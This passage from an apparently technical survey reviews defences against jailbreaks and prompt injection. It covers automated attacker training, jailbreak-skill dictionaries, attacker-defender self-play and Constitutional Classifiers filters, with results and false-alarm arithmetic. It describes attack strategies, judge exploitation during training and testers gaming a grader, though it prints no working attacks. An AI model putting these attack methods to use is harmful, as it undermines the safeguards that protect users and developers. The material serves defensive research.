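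| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 49.5 |

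The reductions on the two larger models are far too big to be due to chance, and performance on ordinary tasks fell only a little. GPT-OSS-20B is an especially useful case because OpenAI had already trained it to rank instructions by authority, yet before PIPETTE the genetic search still hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks.

The zero success rate against Llama is less impressive because the untrained model already resisted TAP on most of these tasks, and 40 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. Both searches also used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters. He and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts might raise the success rates.

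The comparison with Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD doesn't isolate the value of varied attacks, since the defences differ in training method and data. PIPETTE trained on AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools. The tasks are different, but some injected goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account. This overlap may have prepared PIPETTE particularly well for the test.

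These defences differed substantially only against adaptive attacks. Against five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate on Llama was 0.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 0.4% with PIPETTE. On Qwen3.6-27B, it was about 0.5% with both SecOPD and PIPETTE.

### Attackers trained for diversity

Some earlier experiments kept the number of training attacks fixed while changing the attacker. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This trains the attacker to produce each attack $a$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

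$$p(a) = \frac{R(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} R(a').$$

If only two attacks were possible, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the attacker should write the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend towards writing only the first. The sum $Z$ runs over every possible text, so the program has to estimate it. It does this by minimising

$$L(a) = \big(\log Z + \log p(a) - \log R(a)\big)^2,$$

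which is zero for every attack when the probabilities are right. The reward was higher for attacks that drew harmful answers and read like natural text. Lee and colleagues saved the best attacks found along the way and trained a fresh attacker to imitate all of them equally.

An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98.5% of the time against Gemma-2B, the model it was trained against. It wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed completely on nine of ten other models. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded 85.2% of the time on Gemma-2B and between 23% and 77% of the time on the other ten.

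Lee and colleagues then trained six copies of Gemma-2B, each to refuse 1,024 attacks from a different attacker. The copy trained on GFlowNet attacks was the most resistant to attacks from the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. None of the other five copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacks. The number of training attacks can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all six copies. Variety may not explain all of it either, because some of the other attackers wrote varied prompts that seldom worked.

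An attacker that samples texts in proportion to their reward can produce many different texts while mostly using one strategy. If one strategy has 1,000 wordings and another has ten, and all of them are equally effective, the attacker will use the first strategy about 99% of the time.

Training can also go wrong when the estimate of $Z$ is poor. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating $Z$ by comparing attacks in pairs, so that $Z$ cancels out. Its attacker found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier method.

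#### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on easy subjects, such as finding out where someone lives. The paper's method periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from scratch. The old attacks now earn little reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. The method added about 6% to the training time.

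In one experiment, four small models were trained separately on 1,024 attacks from each of several attack-generation methods, then tested with attacks from all the methods. The average attack success rate was 60.4% without this training. It fell to 18.5% after training on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning, to 9.0% with GFlowNet attacks, and to 0.3% with Active Attacks.

These averages include attacks from the same generator as the training data, so it is more informative to test each of the two best methods against a model trained on the other's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new method's attacks.

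The collected attacks were also useful for training other models. Nine larger models had attack success rates between 0.7% and 2.5% after training on 1,024 attacks that the method had found using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Most of the added variety was in the subjects of the attacks. Yun and colleagues noticed that embedding distance could be high even when nearly all the attacks were in one category of harm, so they also measured how often two attacks were in different categories. In a test on unseen attacks, a new category counts as a new task or rule, but it doesn't have to involve a new strategy.

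They also used tests of general ability to measure how much training harmed the model, but these tests can miss overrefusal. One of their example attacks is the question of whether it is wrong to want to hurt people. A model can answer that question without breaking any reasonable rule, so training it to refuse could do harm that these tests wouldn't detect.

### *Adversarial Déjà Vu* and ASCoT

PIPETTE's dictionary and explanation score come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Dabas, Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of skills seen in earlier ones, where a skill is one element of an attack, such as claiming an academic purpose. If the hypothesis is right, a developer can prepare for future attacks by covering the known skills and their combinations.

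*Adversarial Déjà Vu* gathered attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. A language model extracted 16,901 skills, which dictionary learning compressed into about 397 basic ones. To simulate unseen attacks, the study built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones.

The dictionary explained the later attacks well, using an average of five to seven basic skills for each. As the researchers added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, the explanation score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. They take this as a sign that new papers were contributing fewer and fewer new skills.

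Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) creates attacks by combining skills from a dictionary. A language model rewrites a harmful request using, for example, both a claim of authority and a disguise as computer code. The target model then trains on many such combinations instead of the original attacks.

Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks that span several messages, while overrefusal stayed low. The trained open model resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and had similar overrefusal.

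They found that covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding data alone did not. Training on attacks that used a single skill wasn't enough to resist attacks that combined several, so the training data also needed deeper combinations of skills.

Even with a complete dictionary of skills, training could include only a tiny fraction of their combinations. The 397 basic skills can form 78,606 pairs and about 80 billion sets of five. ASCoT therefore depends on the model generalizing from the combinations it sees to the rest.

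### What would count against the recombination hypothesis

The clearest counterexample would be a group of successful new attacks that the old dictionary can't explain. The test so far has been fairly easy, because the later papers appeared within about three months of the cutoff and researchers who publish a new jailbreak have usually read about the earlier ones. A harder test would be to freeze the dictionary at August 2024 and use it to score attacks from each following year, including attacks found by people or programs that hadn't drawn on the earlier papers. If the scores fell steadily, that would mean new skills were still appearing.

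Token search may produce attacks that the hypothesis doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues class it separately from attacks based on human strategies, such as social or rhetorical tricks. They also note that the human strategies tend to recycle the same patterns, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But a string of gibberish that happens to make a model more likely to agree isn't obviously a combination of such tricks. If strings like this keep working against a model trained with ASCoT, the hypothesis covers only part of what an attacker can do.

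A high explanation score can also overstate how much new jailbreaks reuse old skills. Language models write the descriptions and judge the explanations, and they may describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. The dictionary contains almost 400 fairly general skills, which might be enough to explain nearly any persuasive text. Researchers could check this by scoring harmless sales emails or ordinary role-play requests. If these scored as high as jailbreaks do, the score would be poor evidence of reuse.

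PIPETTE's dictionary explained ChatInject attacks only moderately well on Qwen, with a score of about 0.60. But the dictionary contained only the strategies that one attacker had found on 560 tasks, so this score doesn't show whether ChatInject uses a new strategy. The part the dictionary didn't explain could be a strategy that is well known elsewhere.

For a developer, the more important failure would be an attack that the dictionary explains almost perfectly but that works as often on a model trained with ASCoT as on one without that training. The hypothesis would still describe attacks correctly, but training on the skills in advance would not have helped the model resist the attack.

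## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A collection of successful attacks shows where the target model was weak when the developer attacked it. Retraining changes the model, so its next weaknesses may lie outside the collection. He et al. describe collecting attacks on the starting model and then training on them as common practice in industry and research. In the AdvPrompter experiment, this training almost stopped the original attacker, but much of the protection disappeared once the attacker was trained against the retrained model.

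Developers have two ways to keep the attacks up to date. In alternating rounds, they attack the model, retrain it and repeat with new attacks, usually retraining the attacker as well. In self-play, the attacker and the target model learn at the same time, so each batch of attacks and responses updates both. Papers on these methods often call the target model the defender.

### Rewards for attacker and defender

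Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, start from a simple game. The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $a$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a response $y$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(a,y)$ between −1 and 1:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a,y)\,].$$

The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe one, including a refusal, scores at least 0.

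Liu and colleagues prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the judge.

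The rewards in the actual training also cover usefulness. The attacker rewrites either a harmful or a harmless request. The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its response is harmful, and another according to whether it refused when it should have. If both amounts are 1, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
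| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game is still zero-sum, even though the defender has to be useful. Wang and colleagues also use a zero-sum game to train agents, giving the attacker the negative of the defender's average reward for safety and usefulness. One drawback of the rewards in the table is that a safe partial answer to a forbidden request, such as a hint from the algebra tutor, earns less than a refusal.

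Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker gets the defender to write gibberish, it wins, because gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good way to decline. Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a different goal. Let $C(y)$ measure how well a response carries out the request, and $S(y)$ how well it offers safe, related information instead. In simplified form, the rewards are

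$$R_D = \begin{cases} S(y) & \text{harmful request} \\ C(y) & \text{harmless request} \end{cases} \qquad R_A = \begin{cases} C(y) & \text{harmful request} \\ S(y) & \text{harmless request.} \end{cases}$$

Both sides now get a reward of 0 if the defender writes gibberish. On a harmful request, their rewards add up to 1 if the defender fully complies or gives an ideal safe alternative, so the game is no longer zero-sum. To win, the attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. AdvGame's judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one separately, and an attack that changes the meaning of the request can't beat one that preserves it.

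### MART

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, ran four alternating rounds. Both attacker and target started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had no specific safety training. People wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, each labelled with a type of violation and a style of attack, and the researchers kept roughly 700 of them for testing. Each round had four steps:

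1. The attacker received successful attacks from the previous round, or seed prompts in the first round, and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.
4. The target trained on its own answers that had scored well on both measures.

The target therefore trained mainly on attacks it had already handled well. Few answers qualified in the first round, so the researchers also generated some with a safety instruction in the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each attack to find more good ones.

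The table gives violation rates in per cent, as measured by the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seed prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Human attacks from another dataset | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

More than half of the total improvement on both sets of human prompts came in the first round. The attacker kept up with the target in round 2 and then fell behind. Once only about 10% of its attacks worked, it produced too little training material for another round. An attacker that the researchers prompted but never retrained found fewer violations and improved the target least. Token-search attacks drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after one round of retraining.

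The reward model that measured these violations had also selected the training data. People who judged the answers to the held-out seed prompts found that the violation rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half, compared with the reward model's 85%. The reward model overstated the number of violations before training and understated it afterwards. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own test and hardly changed on a public one.

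### How DART and SEAS choose examples

Two later methods change which attacks and answers enter the training data. In Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, the attacker learns only from successful attacks that share few words with its earlier ones. The target writes several answers to each attack, and the attack enters its training data only if exactly one answer passes for both safety and helpfulness. If each of $k$ answers passes with probability $p$, the chance of this is

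$$k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1},$$

which is highest at $p = 1/k$. With five answers, the rule favours attacks that the target handles well about one time in five.

This selects for difficult attacks, but also for the judge's mistakes. Suppose all five answers are unsafe and the judge wrongly passes 10% of unsafe answers. The chance that exactly one passes is $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 33\%$. When that happens, the target trains on an unsafe answer.

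Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B and had people judge its answers to a public set of attacks. The violation rate fell from 34.3% to 16%, compared with 20% for their own version of MART. They also varied the safety reward model by relabelling some of its training data:

| Accuracy of the reward model | Violations after MART | Violations after DART |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
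| 64.1% | 24.3% | 20.7% |
| 65.3% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

With the worst reward model, neither method achieved much. Better labels mattered far more than the choice between the two selection methods.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the unsafe answers as well. In each round, the attacker writes 25,000 attacks, the target answers each one five times, and a safety classifier labels the 125,000 answers. The target then learns from preference pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack. The attacker learns from pairs of one successful and one failed attack. In the experiments, the target trained on 2,000 safety pairs per round, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 ordinary pairs.

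SEAS started from a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training. After three rounds, attack success had fallen from 62.2% to 7.0% on its own test set, and on two public test sets from 24.9% to 5.1% and from 20.4% to 2.5%. After two rounds, attack success on the SEAS test set was 32.9% with supervised training and 11.0% with preference training. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest stayed about the same. DART and SEAS used different models, judges and test prompts, so their violation rates don't show which method selects better examples.

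#### Every attacker against every target

Diao and colleagues also tested each version of the attacker against each version of the target. The table gives attack success by attempt, in per cent.

| Attacker | Target before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
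| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The original attacker hardly ever succeeded against the final target, but the newest attacker succeeded 74% of the time. When attacker and target had trained for the same number of rounds, the attacker's success rates were 55%, 59%, 51% and 74%. By this measure, the target did not become safer, even though it appeared to be becoming very safe on the fixed test sets. The target had not yet trained on the newest attacker's output. That training would probably lower the 74%, since one round of it had cut each earlier attacker's success rate to between 15% and 25%. Another round of training for the attacker might then bring the rate back up.

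The attacker fell behind in MART and pulled ahead in SEAS, so the outcome depends on how fast each side learns. In the three runs by Tava, the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to 40% over 24 updates, while the defender had only 12, each with at most 64 successful attacks.

Part of the improvement in SEAS came from training in stages, not only from fresh attacks. When Diao and colleagues trained the original target once on the same data from all three rounds, attack success on their test set was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% after training in stages.

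### Self-play with one model

Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, has a single model play both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak, reasons about it and rewrites it as an attack. As defender, it then answers the attack without access to the attacker's reasoning. A classifier labels the attack and the response, and the model trains in both roles on these labels. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the request's original intent. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

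For comparison, the researchers trained the defender alone on fixed prompts. They also ran both methods with added training on ordinary conversations. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as percentages. The first three columns of numbers show how often attacks from fixed collections succeeded, and the win rate compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes answered | Win rate |
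|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with ordinary data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with ordinary data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play protected the model more than training the defender alone, but both methods made it much worse at ordinary conversation. Adding ordinary data fixed this but also removed much of self-play's advantage.

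It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from using an attacker that adapts. Liu and colleagues call the fixed prompts attacks, but the dataset they describe consists of plain requests, which an attacker then rewrites. If the defender-only model trained on those plain requests, the comparison mostly shows that training on attacks helps.

AdvGame provides a cleaner comparison because its fixed attacker had learned to format its rewrites correctly but not to make them more effective. On Qwen2.5-7B, training the attacker as well reduced attack success from 16.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak, but only from 5.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench.

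#### Results on unseen attacks

Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen models against attack methods that were absent from training and that search for prompts that work. PAIR and AutoDAN write single prompts, while X-Teaming plans a conversation over several messages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, before and after self-play with ordinary data.

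| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every rate fell, so the protection extended to new strategies. But in conversations the model still broke the rules on most requests, perhaps because the retraining had used only single messages.

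Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's released 7B model and found a smaller improvement against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 45.0% to 37.2%. Their own method, AdvGame, reduced it to 7.2% on the same base model. Token search's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3% with AdvGame and to 23.4% with Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also increased overrefusal on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8% before training.

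### Repairing the reward model

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to break a rule if the reward model scores the violation highly. New attacks don't help in that case, because training on them rewards the same mistake. *ARES* therefore looks for failures in both models. For each attack, its generator also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The main model answers the attack and a judge checks its answer, while the reward model scores the prepared answers. This separates three kinds of failure:

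- The main model behaves safely, but the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score.
- The main model breaks the rule, and the reward model correctly gives a low score.
- The main model breaks the rule, and the reward model approves.

The researchers first retrain the reward model on the cases it got wrong, together with ordinary examples and harmless look-alikes. They then use the retrained reward model to train the main model on the attacks that had worked. In their experiment, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B and the reward model had 4 billion parameters.

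The share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 75% to 95%. XSTest refusals also rose, from 7% to 10%. When the researchers retrained only the main model, on 3,000 successful attacks, the share of safe answers reached 86%. When they also repaired the reward model, it reached 91% with 2,000 examples, so that repair probably accounts for much of the difference.

A second round of attacks caused violations 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%. This is a weaker test than the one in SEAS, because the generator adjusts which topics and tactics it combines but never trains on the repaired model. The researchers say that many of the remaining failures were ambiguous and that eliminating them would cause more overrefusal. They repaired the model only once, so they didn't measure the increase.

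### How repeated rounds go wrong

#### The attacker repeats itself

Generating more attacks doesn't guarantee new kinds of attack. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When they trained the two against each other in self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender that learns to block the most common tactic pushes the attacker toward others.

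Repeatedly retraining the defender may only delay the attacks from becoming less varied. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared an attacker whose defender kept learning with one whose defender stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the average distance between attacks on the same goal was 89% of its original value with the learning defender and 50% with the fixed one. Even after a defender update, attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those that resembled earlier failures, which encourages repetition. Each setting was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

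Replaying old attacks won't broaden the attacker's search. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) reduces the attacker's reward when its attacks lack variety, and DART rejects attacks worded too much like earlier ones, but neither method guarantees a new strategy. People can add strategies that the attacker hasn't found.

#### The defender forgets earlier attacks

If each round trains only on new attacks, the defender may lose its resistance to old ones. Replay addresses this directly by mixing stored attacks into later rounds, as in the growing pool described earlier. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a pool of past experience and chooses from it with an upper confidence bound. In its standard form, this rule ranks item $i$ by

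$$\bar v_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the item's average value so far, $n_i$ is how often training has drawn it, $N$ is the total number of draws and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Items that have proved useful come up often, while neglected ones eventually get another turn.

In SEAS, the original attacker's success rate kept falling as the target trained on newer attacks, so the target showed no forgetting. However, three rounds with related attacks are a weak test of whether forgetting occurs. A developer can check for it with little extra work by rerunning old attacks after each round.

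#### Attacker and defender cycle

Each side can also keep reacting to the other's latest change without making lasting progress. Suppose the defender can't tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless look-alike, and the rewards are those in the first table. If the defender refuses both, the attacker does best by sending harmless requests. The defender then learns to answer, the attacker switches to harmful requests, the defender goes back to refusing, and the cycle repeats.

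This game has an equilibrium in which the attacker sends harmful requests a third of the time and the defender refuses two-thirds of the time. The defender's average reward is then $2/3$, but it still answers a third of the harmful requests. The safety theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a defender that can choose the right response to each prompt separately, and to do that the defender has to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart.

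Replay can slow a cycle by keeping both kinds of request in the training data. AdvGame instead generates attacks and responses with a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used only the latest weights, attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. They attribute this to overfitting to recent changes. The result shows that averaging helps, but not that the models were cycling.

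A population of opponents should help too, because an attack that exploits one defender's latest change may fail against the others. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a diverse population of defenders that were learning at the same time. MART, DART, SEAS and Self-RedTeam each used one attacker and one defender, so they don't test this. In SEAS, no old attacker regained success against a newer target, which would have been the sign of a cycle.

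#### Both sides exploit the judge

Judge errors can reward the defender as well as the attacker, because a violation the judge misses counts as a safe response. The attacker can also change the intent of the request instead of disguising it. Against a fixed defender, Liu and colleagues' attacker kept the original intent only about 60% of the time by the end of training.

If the judge makes mistakes, performance during training can look better than it is. When Paulus and colleagues had AdvGame's judge score responses separately instead of comparing them, the attacker and defender both earned higher rewards in validation, but attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Replaying stored examples doesn't correct their wrong labels, and a population of attackers and defenders can all exploit the same judge's errors.

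Testing with a different judge can reveal some of these errors. Liu and colleagues trained a model with one classifier as judge, and its safety still improved when they measured it with another. But two classifiers may miss the same errors, so developers also need people to label samples from every round. In DART, it made a large difference when people relabelled the reward model's training data.

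People who label answers to a fixed set of prompts can correct the judge's mistakes, but they won't discover attacks that nobody tried. Finding those requires people to attack the retrained model themselves, which Ge and colleagues recommend but leave to future work.

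## Filters trained on generated attacks

Developers can also use generated attacks to train a filter, a separate classifier that blocks the main model's inputs or outputs. This leaves the main model unchanged. A filter only has to decide whether a text is allowed, so it can be much smaller than the model it protects.

### From attacks to labelled examples

An input filter reads what the user sends, and an output filter reads the model's reply. In the dialogue about shares, the message that hides the request in a story becomes a "forbidden" example for the input filter, and the reply that recommends the shares becomes one for the output filter. If the model had only explained the risks, its reply would be an "allowed" example, but the user's message would still be labeled "forbidden".

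With $y = 1$ for forbidden texts, $y = 0$ for allowed ones, and $q$ for the filter's estimate of the probability that a text is forbidden, the usual loss is

$$L = -y \log q - (1-y)\log(1-q).$$

Training examples for a filter take less work to produce than those for the main model because nobody has to write a better reply. But a filter can only block, so it can't offer the algebra student a hint, and if it blocks a web page because of a prompt injection, the user's task stops too. As with the main model, the allowed examples need to include benign inputs that resemble attacks.

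### Thresholds and base rates

The filter blocks a text when $q$ reaches a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests. The developer can change the threshold without any training.

Even a very low false alarm rate can be a problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks one attack and $0.001 \times 9{,}999 \approx 10$ harmless requests. In general, if $b$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, the number of harmless requests blocked for each attack caught is

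$$\frac{f\,(1-b)}{t\,b}.$$

With $t = 90\%$ the answer rises from 10 to about 11, and with $f = 1\%$ it rises to about 100. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more here than catching the last few percent of attacks.

Lowering the threshold can block even more harmless requests for each additional attack caught. Suppose a lower threshold raises $t$ from 90% to 99% and $f$ from 0.1% to 1%. In a million requests, the filter catches nine more attacks and blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, or about 1,000 for each additional attack. That might be acceptable for a rule about biological weapons but not for one about financial advice.

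Test sets can hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests for *JailbreaksOverTime*. On that mixture, a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would block only about 20 harmless requests while catching up to 3,900 attacks.

### Filtering injuries out of stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with this approach, which used a model that continued stories. The rule was that no character may be injured in the continuation. The model read three sentences and wrote a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored the result. If the score was too high, the model tried again.

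The classifier first trained on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly free of injuries. The researchers then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of them, so many of the supposed attacks became allowed examples.
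2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the contractors' attacks. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers. With the tool, the average time to find a successful attack rose from 13 to 26 minutes. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval: 31 to 67 minutes).

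Training on the attacks about doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but a contractor with the tool still succeeded in under half an hour. The remaining failures were mostly less blatant, such as a death that the story only implied. However, the researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the classifier themselves in other ways, so the contractors' times probably overstate its security.

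Most of the reliability on ordinary stories came from the threshold. Ziegler and colleagues blocked any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. At this setting, the original and final classifiers each missed only two of 2,447 injuries and blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the model could write another continuation. A chatbot can't replace a user's question with a different one, so blocking a quarter of harmless requests would make it much less useful.

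### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built filters against jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its researchers had also tried fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not carry over reliably, for example from text to code. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained the filters instead:

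1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed accidental refusals.
3. Programs and language models rewrote these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them, applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining several such changes.
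4. For the prototype, a model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including attacks spread over several messages.
5. An input filter and an output filter trained on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The output filter has to work while the model is still writing. Its training labels apply to the whole reply, but it produces a score $s_k$ after each token $k$ and stops the reply if the score passes the threshold. During training, the researchers gradually replaced this score with the highest score so far:

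$$q_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The highest score matches how the filter works in use, since it can't restart a reply after stopping it. Starting with separate scores makes training more stable, because every token then contributes to learning.

In one test with 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%, but about 1.2% of the replies revealed harmful information before the filter stopped them. A test that scores only finished replies would not detect this failure.

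#### Testing the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. No attack in their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

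When the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude with only its usual safety training, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The 14% is low because many testers had weakened the questions to get past the filters. Some testers with the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example by getting Claude to write very long answers that mentioned many of the expected topics.

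The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A system that blocks so much is hard to jailbreak, so the main result from the human testers is weak evidence of how well a filter with an acceptable false alarm rate would resist jailbreaks.

#### The usable version

For a second version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the allowed list and generated more training data. They also adjusted the input and output thresholds, choosing the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

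They tested this version against generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, some of which used techniques absent from training. The filters reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary conversations refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But these attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

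Without the examples generated from the allowed list, the filters caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate, even though the training data still included the pool of ordinary harmless text. The generated attacks from step 4 had improved the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the second version because supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to forbidden content. They still trained that version on examples rewritten with jailbreak techniques.

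The false alarms were also unevenly spread, which the average of 0.38 points does not show. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. A chemist would notice the filters much more than most users would. Larger filters did better on such questions, so some of these errors probably came from limited understanding of chemistry.

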